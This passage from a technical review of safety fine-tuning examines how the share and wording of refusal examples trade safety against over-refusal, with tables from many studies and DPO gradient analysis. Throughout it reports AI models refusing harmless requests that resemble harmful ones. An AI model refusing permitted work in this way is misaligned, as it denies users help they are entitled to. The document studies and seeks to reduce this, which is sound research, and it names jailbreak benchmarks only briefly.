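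Bianchi and colleagues found that making safety examples about 3% of the training data, a few hundred in all, made the models substantially safer without noticeably lowering their scores on standard tests of ability. Larger shares led the models to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

The result applies to direct requests. The test sets contained 518 prompts, covering malicious instructions, hateful requests, controversial topics, dangerous household advice and harmful questions. The examples are all plainly worded, and none resembles a jailbreak. Bianchi and colleagues measured harm mainly with a model that scores responses from 0 to 4, which they had trained on ratings from the same collection that supplied their training questions. They argue that this overlap should not affect the evaluation because the test prompts come from elsewhere. They used OpenAI's moderation tool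 as a second measure.

Meta's Llama 2 paper, also from 2023, describes a similar experiment on a much larger scale. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows supervised fine-tuning, Touvron and colleagues kept the helpfulness data at roughly 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to roughly 100,000. Models trained on more safety data got higher safety scores and about the same average helpfulness scores from Meta's own reward models, but they also refused borderline harmless requests more often.

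Lu and colleagues applied the same recipe to more recent models, using a training mix with just under 5% refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more than 75%. All three also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful. With the same share of refusals, the smallest model refused noticeably fewer harmful prompts, which is a reason not to treat any percentage as a general rule.

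Adding new refusal examples raises the weight on refusals and also gives the model new requests to learn from. When Bianchi and colleagues went from 500 to 1,000 safety examples, they doubled that weight and added 500 harmful requests that the model had not seen before. The Llama 2 experiment also changed both the weight and the requests.

### Refusals attached to harmless questions

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of new harmful requests by using none in training. They studied models that accept images as well as text. Such models usually combine a language model that has already learned to refuse with an image encoder and a connector between them. They are then trained further on image questions, and nearly all the answers in that training are compliant. The resulting models refuse many harmful text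 requests but comply when the same requests are presented as images.

They first altered VLGuard, a safety dataset of images, questions and refusals. Replacing the harmful images with random harmless ones, or shortening the explained refusals to a single sentence, made little difference to safety in most cases. They therefore suspected that the safety gains came mostly from the share of refusals in the data, and tested whether refusals would still help if the questions were harmless.

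For that test they took 2,000 examples from a medical dataset and replaced the answers with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary image questions, so that refusals made up 28.6% of the data, and fine-tuned four models on the mix. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs a picture with harmful keywords, fell from 96.4% to 5.6%. On FigStep, which prints the harmful request as a list with blank items for the model to fill in, its ASR fell from 100% to 0.2%. After fine-tuning, none of the four models had an ASR above 5.6% on either attack. Accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed for the LLaVA-v1.5 models but fell substantially for the other two on one of the two tests.

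Training on refused medical questions can't have taught the models what is harmful, because the new data contained nothing harmful. It may have revived an ability they already had to recognize harmful requests, or it may have taught them a less selective habit of refusing. Wang and colleagues argue that it revived the existing ability. If the model had simply learned to refuse 28.6% of the time, the attack success rate should have ended up around 70%, and performance on ordinary questions should have dropped by 15 to 20%. Instead, the refusals were concentrated on the attacks. The model must have been distinguishing attacks from ordinary questions, and they conclude that it did so using knowledge from its earlier training.

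This rules out random refusal, but the attacks differ from the ordinary questions in more than harm. Both attacks use images with printed text in an unusual layout, while the 5,000 questions that the model practised answering came from LLaVA's own training data. A model that had learned to answer whatever looks like LLaVA's training data and refuse unfamiliar images would also do well on these tests. The trained models show signs of this. LLaVA-v1.5-7B still answered 99.9% of a sample from LLaVA's own data, but only 88.4% of a sample from another harmless dataset, down from 100% before the training. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 85.9% of that second sample. Wang and colleagues attribute this to image descriptions, which the models had learned to refuse because they are common in the medical data. Their tests don't include harmless lists printed in the FigStep layout, which would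 have shown whether the models refused those too.

Two further details may make the safety figures look somewhat better than they are. Wang and colleagues trained the models to produce one fixed refusal sentence, then used string matching to measure attacks. They also left out the token that ends the reply, so the models kept writing after the refusal, and string matching would count the reply as a refusal whatever followed.

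Results on text-only requests support the idea that training on refusals without harmful content mostly revives refusal behavior the model already has. LLaVA-v1.5-7B refused 75.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest before this training and 82.0% after it. It refused 96.5% after training on VLGuard, which pairs refusals with harmful requests. So the content of refusal examples matters when the model still has something to learn about refusing, and a base model that has never learned to refuse would have a lot to learn.

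The share of refusals also mattered. In five runs that combined increasing numbers of refused medical questions with the same number of ordinary examples, a 28.6% share of refusals was enough to counter both attacks, but FigStep remained largely effective at smaller shares. When Wang and colleagues instead put refusals into the main stage of image training, at 2% and 5% of a 665,000-example dataset, the attack success rate was still about 60% on MM-SafetyBench and above 99% on FigStep. The 2% run contained about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as the successful fine-tuning run, which suggests that the share of refusals matters more than their number. The comparison isn't clean, because the main stage also trained all the parameters and started from an earlier version of the model.

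### Training on refusals alone

When α is 1, there are no ordinary examples. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, use this setting as a baseline for a method that edits a small part of the model. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models separately for each of five categories of request, each time making four passes over about 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tested each of the 30 resulting models on 500 new prompts from the same category and 500 harmless ones.

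Judged by harmful prompts alone, the baseline was excellent, with refusal rates of 93% to 100%. But the models also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of the harmless prompts, and Kasliwal and colleagues call them unusable. Their figures for Gemma-3-4B show how much this varied by category (in %):

| Category in training | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
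|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 64.6 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 18.6 |
| Crime | 34.8 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 57.0 |
| Sexual content | 8.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 68.6 |
| Health advice | 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 83.4 |
| Legal opinions | 1.0 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 90.8 |

The less often the original model refused requests in a category, the greater the damage. One would expect this from the gradient of cross-entropy, since the 700 refusals change a model most when it starts out willing to answer, and the data contains no examples to counteract them. Another explanation is that requests for health and legal advice look more like ordinary questions than hateful requests do. Results from five categories in one model aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

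Few developers would train this way. Kasliwal and colleagues used the baseline to show the advantages of their own method, and did not mix in ordinary examples or stop the training earlier. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about α = 1 but little about supervised fine-tuning in general.

Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples. This left the refusals unchanged but raised their share of the data from about a quarter to about two thirds. The two image attacks already succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against all four models in this comparison, so their success rate could hardly fall further. Refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts rose by 2.5 to 10 points, but the share of its safe prompts that the models answered fell by 16 to 44 points, depending on the model.

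*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that halving the share of harmful prompts in the training data made attacks succeed more often but reduced refusals of harmless prompts. Models of 8 and 3 billion parameters were first trained only on harmful adversarial prompts. An equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks was then added, with the harmful prompts and their order unchanged. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one selection of training prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with a random selection. Refusals of harmless prompts in jailbreak style fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. Some of the drop in refusals of harmless prompts must come from the particular harmless prompts added, which were chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

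Xue and colleagues compare α = 1 with α = 0.2 more directly. They rewrote the harmful training requests to make them harmless and measured how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused them. The rate was 3.6% before training, 100% with α = 1 and 71.4% with α = 0.2. For rewrites that kept less of the original wording, the rates were 2.0%, 96.4% and 45.4%. Lowering α to 0.2 evidently reduces refusals of harmless requests, but they remain a serious problem. The paper doesn't report ASR separately for the two values, so we can't tell how much the lower one weakened safety.

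### Varying the share while the refusals stay the same

A few experiments use the same refusal examples in every run and vary the amount of ordinary data. They come closer to isolating the effect of weight, because the harmful requests stay the same while their share of the data changes.

The most fully documented is by Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, who trained a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters. It had already been through supervised fine-tuning on 291,223 general examples and refused almost nothing. In a separate safety stage, they used 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests in every run, and added enough general data to make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the mix. Refusals therefore ranged from 76% of the examples down to 34%, far above the doses that Bianchi and colleagues tried. Four of the six runs came out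 as follows:

| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The model refused all 16 harmful requests in every run with 30% general data or less. Raising refusals from 59% to 76% of the mix therefore did not measurably improve safety, but it did increase over-refusal. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% general data and report that over-refusal stops falling at 50% and rises again at 60%. That rise is two prompts, with one run at each setting, and they acknowledge that it may be noise. The drop from 11 refused harmless requests to 2 or 3 is less likely to be noise.

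Their development runs showed the same pattern. With 1,539 refusals and only 200 general examples, the model refused half of the harmless test requests. Increasing the general examples to 1,700 reduced this to 23.5%, although refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 16 of 16 to 14 of 16. For the final model, they added more helpful answers, partly by repeating examples about people in crisis. Refusals made up 44% of that mix. On a larger test, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, so at least one setting in this range worked well on a test of adequate size.

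When training has several stages, the share of refusals depends on which examples are counted. In the Manacá runs, refusals were 44% of the safety stage but only about 0.5% of all the examples the model had seen since its initial training. A later stage probably has more effect than its size suggests, because the model doesn't return to the earlier data afterwards. A developer who mixes refusals into one long training run, as Bianchi and colleagues did, can't reuse a percentage from a short safety stage added at the end.

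*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports a comparable sweep with 4,000 refusal examples and 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so refusals fall from 50% of the data to 17%. More general data preserved more of the models' abilities but reduced the gain in safety, and no setting was best for both. Like the Manacá sweep, this one has the weakness that the length of the run changes along with the share of refusals, since adding general examples makes the run longer.

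A larger share of safety examples may help most when a model is trained further after the safety stage. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varies the proportion of safety examples for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and tests the models on AdvBench immediately after the safety stage and again after fine-tuning on other data. Larger proportions improved the results of both tests, but the second more. At very high proportions, the models were no safer immediately after the safety stage, and their answers matched reference answers noticeably less well. The immediate test may show less benefit because AdvBench consists of direct commands, which a model can learn to refuse from few examples. Once the model refuses nearly all of them, that test can't detect any further strengthening, but a test after later fine-tuning still can.

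The share of refusal examples at which returns flatten is uncertain. Bianchi and colleagues found that a few per cent was enough, Wang and colleagues needed 28.6% with refusals of harmless questions, and the Manacá model reached its ceiling at some share below 59%. These figures come from different stages of training and different starting models, and they mostly reflect the point at which a particular test could no longer show improvement. The shrinking gradient gives some reason to expect flattening in general, but not at any particular share.

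*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 safety examples in combination with 600 to 1,400 harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal. It uses 1,200 of each because this combination gave the best balance. Tuning both amounts is sensible, but the result is specific to that data and those models.

### Added weight and added variety

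Adding more refusal examples doesn't always help. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics, which tends to weaken their refusals, and mixes in different proportions of safety data to prevent this. A small number of safety examples from the Aegis dataset reduced the attack success rate (ASR) considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, safety worsened as the proportion grew. *DataRx* suggests that the Aegis examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the model overfitted to those and missed the wider pattern, and that many of the BeaverTails examples were noisy or of poor quality.

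Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. It does cast doubt on the idea that giving refusal examples more weight always makes a model safer, especially if the model already refuses well. Such a model may have learned from a much broader set of harms than the new examples cover, and giving a narrow set a lot of weight could replace some of what it had learned.

At least eight published experiments, including the one for Llama 2, vary the amount or share of refusal data over several settings. Bianchi and colleagues, Touvron and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues add new examples as they increase the weight on refusals. The Manacá and *Decoupling Safety* sweeps keep the set of refusals fixed, so they show the effect of a larger share without more variety, but neither tests more variety at a constant share. Sweeps of α itself are rarer. Xue and colleagues come closest,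 but they compare only two values and report refusal rates only on harmless prompts.

An inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of weight from the effect of variety. With 20,000 ordinary examples, one could train a model on 200 different refusals, a second on the same 200 repeated five times, and a third on 1,000 different refusals. Refusals would make up 4.8% of the data for both the second and third models. Any difference between the first and second models would be due to weight, and any difference between the second and third to variety. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

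None of the sweeps reports separate results for categories of harm that the training data left out. Bianchi and colleagues come closest, since their test prompts are from different sources than their training questions, but the topics may well overlap. Kasliwal and colleagues trained on one category at a time but tested the refusal-only models on the same category. Refusal rates on the other four categories would probably have been high, because a model that refuses 90% of harmless prompts is unlikely to answer many harmful ones of any kind. Giving refusals more weight can therefore seem to improve coverage of unseen harms when it has only made the model refuse more of everything, so a test on new categories also needs harmless prompts from those categories.

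## How added weight on refusals spreads to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine users of a product. "Can you help me" and "create a video" appear in countless ordinary requests, and only the deception makes this one harmful. But the training example doesn't mark which part justifies the refusal, so training links refusal to every part of the request. Giving refusal examples more weight strengthens refusal's link to the harmless phrases as well as to the harm.

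### How a harmless phrase comes to trigger refusals

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the probability of refusing depends on only two features of a request, whether it is harmful and whether it contains a certain harmless phrase:

p(refusal) = σ(b + u × harm + v × phrase)

Each feature is 0 or 1, and σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)) turns the total score into a probability. In the training data, every harmful request contains the phrase and no ordinary request does. Each refusal example therefore gives u and v the same gradient, −(1 − p), so if both start at zero, they stay equal as they grow. The ordinary examples have neither feature, so they affect only b and keep it at, say, −4.

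| Training | u | v | Harmful request refused | Harmless request with the phrase refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate weight on refusals | 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Heavier weight on refusals | 6 | 6 | 99.97% | 88.1% |
| Moderate weight, with harmless examples that contain the phrase | 8 | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The heavier weight adds less than two points to refusals of harmful requests but 38 points to refusals of harmless ones. Adding more ordinary examples wouldn't prevent this, because none of them contains the phrase. Harmless examples that do contain it have a gradient of +p on v, so training on them lowers v, and u must then grow for the model to keep refusing harmful requests. This remedy works only if the model can represent harm separately from the phrase, which the toy model assumes.

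In a real model, the kernel K introduced earlier governs how far a refusal learned on one request carries over to another. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. K was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and it stayed about as high throughout supervised fine-tuning, so this training doesn't seem to teach the model to tell them apart. Refusal also spreads somewhat to requests that look nothing like harmful ones. Partway through the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form had risen to about 10%.

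### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for what remains of a harmful training request after the harm is removed. To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. They submitted the rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if the model didn't answer. For instance, the filing-cabinet request became a question about how to access a cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

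If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on the harmful requests should refuse the triggers, and the uncensored Llama 3 did in the earlier comparison of α. Xue and colleagues found the same with Llama-2-7B-Chat after prefix-augmented training, which puts a short affirmative opening before each refusal. The share of triggers it refused rose from 22.2% to 66.9% with α = 0.2 and to 94.7% with α = 1. For looser rewrites that dropped several events or objects, the share rose from 3.2% to 31.7% and 61.9% at the same two weights. The model refused less often when requests were further from the training requests, as the hypothesis predicts, and the heavier weight increased refusals at every distance they tried.

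They also looked for the link in the model's internal vectors. For each request in Koala, a collection of ordinary dialogue, they compared the vector at the last token with the vectors for the triggers and averaged the similarity over the 5 to 20 nearest triggers. Requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than requests it answered. This fits the hypothesis but is only a correlation, and a request that resembles a trigger probably also resembles the harmful request behind it.

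Their remedy changes the harmless training data but not the loss or the refusals. They replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, with helpful answers. They tested this with ordinary SFT, with prefix-augmented SFT, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a rule rewards it for harmless ones. The table gives refusals of harmless requests and ASR, both in %. JailbreakBench here means the harmless half of that benchmark, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.

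| Model and training | Harmless data | Koala refused | JailbreakBench refused | OR-Bench (hard) refused | SORRY-Bench ASR | HEx-PHI ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | none | 5.0 | 10 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 57.2 | 96 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, SFT | triggers | 21.1 | 56 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7 | 67 | 98.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
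| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | triggers | 4.4 | 18 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2, before training | none | 7.8 | 56 | 4.9 | 47.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2, prefix-augmented SFT | Alpaca | 33.3 | 92 | 99.9 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2, prefix-augmented SFT | triggers | 12.2 | 39 | 55.3 | 25.1 | 5.8 |

(The attacks on Llama 2 prefill part of the answer.)

The trigger data reduced over-refusal in all three settings, but attacks succeeded more often, especially after reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals under SFT below the level of the untrained model, but their figures don't show this on any benchmark.

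The Alpaca runs are also an unusually easy baseline to beat. After SFT with Alpaca data, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which suggests very aggressive training. But in nearly every test, the models that Lu and colleagues trained on a mix of Alpaca data and refusals still answered most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

The harmless data may have to match the harmful requests closely. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on triggers with one element removed, such as the word "legally", the model refused 54.6% of Koala requests, almost as many as with Alpaca, while the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. I find it surprising that such a small change undid most of the benefit, and I would want a replication before relying on this result.

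### The refusal sentence and the reason behind it

Training links harmless phrases to whatever response follows them, so the wording of that response may matter too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the responses. They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and split each response into a refusal sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request without declining it. For a request about making counterfeit money, the rationale is that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties.

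They mixed each version of the responses with 1,024 Alpaca examples and trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models trained on the usual format, a refusal sentence followed by a rationale, refused 51% to 63% of XSTest's safe prompts, while those trained on the rationale alone refused 25% to 35%. Removing the refusal sentence hardly reduced safety. On two sets of direct harmful requests, the rationale-only models complied at most 6% of the time, compared with 3% for the usual format. Average compliance on four jailbreak benchmarks was 13% to 20% with the rationale alone and 14% to 21% with the usual format.

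Length doesn't explain the rationales' advantage over the refusal sentences. The rationales are about four times as long, but they kept nearly all of the advantage when cut to one sentence, about the length of a refusal sentence. Naming the requested act in the rationale helped further. Llama refused 20% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on such rationales, compared with 34% after training on generic ones.

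Many of the refusals of harmless requests seem to come from training on responses that all begin the same way. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence to the end of the response, Llama's refusals of safe prompts fell from 61% to 40%. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, refusals rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. The same opening raised refusals by 11 to 20 percentage points in the other three models. A fixed opening gives the model one short response to associate with harmful requests and anything resembling them, and cross-entropy loss has its strongest effect on openings.

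Kim and Kim also directly tested the link between particular words and refusals. In each run, they chose one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and added a refusal sentence only to responses to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256. When the chosen word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or 90% when any other word was chosen. The result for "money" is weaker, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any of the others was. Each figure comes from only 50 requests.

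The target text also affects how much over-refusal a larger dose of safety examples causes. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, which with 1,024 ordinary examples raises their share from 20% to 67%. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts changed as follows (in %):

| Target response | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 52 → 84 | 44 → 59 | 50 → 60 | 69 → 80 |
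| Refusal sentence and rationale | 61 → 65 | 51 → 57 | 56 → 58 | 63 → 66 |
| Rationale only | 29 → 30 | 25 → 32 | 32 → 40 | 35 → 46 |

Compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests was already at most 5% with 256 examples, so adding more could reduce it only slightly. The larger sets increased refusals of harmless requests most when the training response was the bare refusal sentence, perhaps because a model can learn to produce that sentence without using the details of the request. To give a rationale about counterfeiting, the model must at least recognize that the request involves counterfeiting. The larger sets also contain new requests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight.

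These over-refusal figures are probably too high for the models that learned refusal sentences. Kim and Kim's judge counts a response as a refusal if it contains any disclaimer, even when an answer follows. One such response apologises for having no physical abilities and then explains how to shoot a goal in football. A model that has learned to open with an apology will produce more responses of this kind.

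### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues add a stage before ordinary SFT, with a different loss, that trains the model to separate 500 harmful requests from XSTest's 250 safe prompts. This loss pulls together the model's middle-layer vectors for requests of the same kind and pushes apart those for requests of different kinds, most strongly when they are hard to distinguish. The later layers stay frozen. They aim to reduce K between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, so that later refusal updates affect the look-alikes less.

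Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, K can't exceed a limit that falls as the internal vectors become less similar. Lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower K, but K did fall in their measurements. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the added stage reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 66% after ordinary training to 29%, and Llama-3-8B's from 41% to 15%. Refusals of harmful requests fell by no more than two percentage points. The added stage also reduced ability somewhat, and Llama-3-8B's score on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

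They also tried adding XSTest prompts to the SFT data. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench to 47%, left Llama-3-8B's at 41%, and made little difference on most other benchmarks. This seems to be only weak evidence against harmless contrast examples, because the 250 prompts would make up barely 1% of the mix and weren't written to match the harmful requests in it. In the contrastive stage, a sampler balances the same prompts against the harmful ones, so they also carry far more weight there. Xue and colleagues' trigger data closely matched the harmful requests and were about as numerous.

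### FalseReject

Developers who want more contrast examples can use *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories. A language model first extracts people, places, objects and concepts from existing harmful prompts and links them in a graph. A second model uses the graph to write a request that seems harmful but isn't, then revises it in response to criticism from a third. The program keeps a request only if at least one model in a test pool refuses it and it passes a final check for harmlessness. About 15,000 of the requests are for training, and human annotators selected the 1,100 in the test set.

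*FalseReject* changes the form of the training answers as well as the requests. Each answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a note of caution. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these examples substantially reduces over-refusal without compromising safety. Because both the requests and the answers changed, it is hard to know how much each contributes. Measured over-refusal also depends on the evaluator. The judge that Kim and Kim used would count many of these answers as refusals because they contain warnings.

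### Over-refusal without refusal examples

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) question whether refusal examples cause over-refusal. They trained four base models without refusal examples, using Alpaca examples and harmful requests with harmful answers. Their losses, which a later section describes, pushed the models away from the harmful answers. At successive points in training, they compared how safe each model was with how often it refused XSTest's safe prompts.

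As the models became safer, they refused more of the safe prompts. This trade-off followed the same curve as in models trained on the same requests with refusals, using the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham conclude that refusal examples are not the reason for over-refusal and that the training method has little effect on the trade-off.

Their experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusal examples, but refusal examples could also cause it when they are present. The result is also compatible with the trigger explanation. Pushing a model away from a harmful answer about a fake testimonial video also changes how it responds to "create a video", and in the toy model this would raise v just as training on a refusal does. Both kinds of training used the same harmful requests, without harmless counterparts.

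Later work suggests that the broader claim about training methods is too strong. Kim and Kim roughly halved over-refusal by changing the responses while keeping the harmful requests fixed. Contrastive refinement, introduced in a paper with the same first author as the 2024 paper, also reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety.

### Whether safer models have to refuse more

Training on harmless contrast examples can make a model less safe. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham took words from 1,000 harmful requests, generated 3,335 harmless requests containing them, and added these to the training data with answers from another model. With both of their losses, Llama-7B ended up less safe than it did without the added examples. When they increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to give some answers in languages other than English. Attacks also succeeded more often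 after training on the trigger data, and after training on the harmless jailbreak-style prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*.

Much of the over-refusal in these experiments was probably avoidable, because changing the target text or adding a contrastive stage could halve it at similar levels of safety. A developer who gives refusals more weight while using stock refusal sentences and generic ordinary data should expect a lot of over-refusal, partly because of those choices.

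Removing all over-refusal looks much harder. Models still refused 15% to 29% of OR-Bench's hard prompts after contrastive refinement, and more than half after training with the trigger data. Some over-refusal may be unavoidable, since refusal training only works if refusals spread beyond the training requests. Some requests are also harmful only because of an intention that their wording doesn't reveal. The toy model suggests that well-matched contrast examples should keep over-refusal low even as the weight on refusals rises, but none of these experiments varied that weight with such examples in the training data.

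## Preference losses and when they stop teaching refusal

Cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of a refusal until the refusal is likely. A preference loss compares the refusal with a harmful answer, so its gradient also shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore nearly stop training on a harmful request before the model has learned to refuse it. How soon this happens depends on the settings. In published comparisons, however, DPO has often produced models that refuse too much.

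### The DPO gradient

Let y⁺ be the refusal and y⁻ the harmful answer. The "change" of a response is again its log-probability relative to the frozen reference model, and the margin compares the two changes:

m = change(y⁺) − change(y⁻)

If training starts from the reference model, m starts at zero. The DPO loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β × m)

where σ is the same function as in the toy model and β is a positive setting. The derivative of −log σ(s) is −σ(−s), so the chain rule gives

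∇L = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the bracket, but they still help determine m. Training steps against this gradient, which pushes the refusal up and the harmful answer down with the same weight, σ(−βm). The weight is 0.5 at the start. It rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way and falls towards 0 as the margin grows:

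| Margin | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with β = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weight with β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weight with β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The β at the front of the gradient scales all pairs equally, so changing the learning rate can offset it. The β inside σ determines how large a pair's margin must be before the pair adds little to the gradient.

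A margin of 20 means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown by a factor of about 485 million. Small changes per token can add up to this much because these are probabilities of whole responses. A harmful answer of 200 tokens provides the entire margin if each token becomes about 10% less likely. For a 20-token refusal to provide it, every token would have to become 2.7 times as likely, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above 37%. The refusal's contribution is also limited because a log-probability can't rise above zero. If the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −8, the refusal can add at most 8 to the margin, whereas the harmful answer's log-probability can fall without limit. Large margins are therefore likely to come mostly from the harmful answer.

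### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the margin, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. With β at 0.1:

| Change for the refusal | Change for the harmful answer | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −20 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −5 | −25 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

In the last row, training has made the refusal 148 times less likely. A probability of 0.5, for example, would fall to about 0.003. This drop in the chosen response's probability while the gap keeps growing is called likelihood displacement. Since both responses in the pair have lost probability, other responses must have gained it. These could be refusals in different words, other harmful answers or nonsense, and the loss does not favour any of them over the others.

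The formula also gives a condition for when this happens. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small DPO step, the change in log p(y⁺ | x) is proportional to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

This is negative if g⁻ points in much the same direction as g⁺ and is larger. A long harmful answer probably has the larger gradient, because its gradient sums over more tokens. But a refusal and a harmful answer share few words, so their gradients should overlap little. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether displacement affects refusals.

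Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tracked the probability of the preferred responses while training Gemma-2-9B on a public safety dataset. It fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety data. Yet the DPO-trained model complied with far fewer harmful requests. Its ASR on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 6.7%, and its refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 2.0% to 11.1%. Likelihood displacement, the drop in the probability of preferred responses, therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten how to refuse, although it may help explain why answers get worse. Gemma's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.37 to 3.58 under DPO and to 2.13 under SafeDPO.

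### Whether DPO under-trains refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. Their analysis treats the whole reply as a single token with one raw score. When the refusal's score has risen by C more than the harmful answer's, the DPO weight is at most about e^(−βC). They conclude that DPO stops raising the refusal's score once that score has risen slightly more than the harmful answer's, which leaves the refusal less likely than a developer would want.

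The bound is correct, but the conclusion depends on β. The filing-cabinet example from earlier, in which the model gave 0.05 to "I", 0.60 to "Sure" and 0.35 to everything else, can serve as a test. Suppose that the scores can move independently. DPO then raises the score of "I" and lowers that of "Sure" by equal amounts and leaves the others where they were:

| Margin | Probability of "I" | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.5 |
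|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

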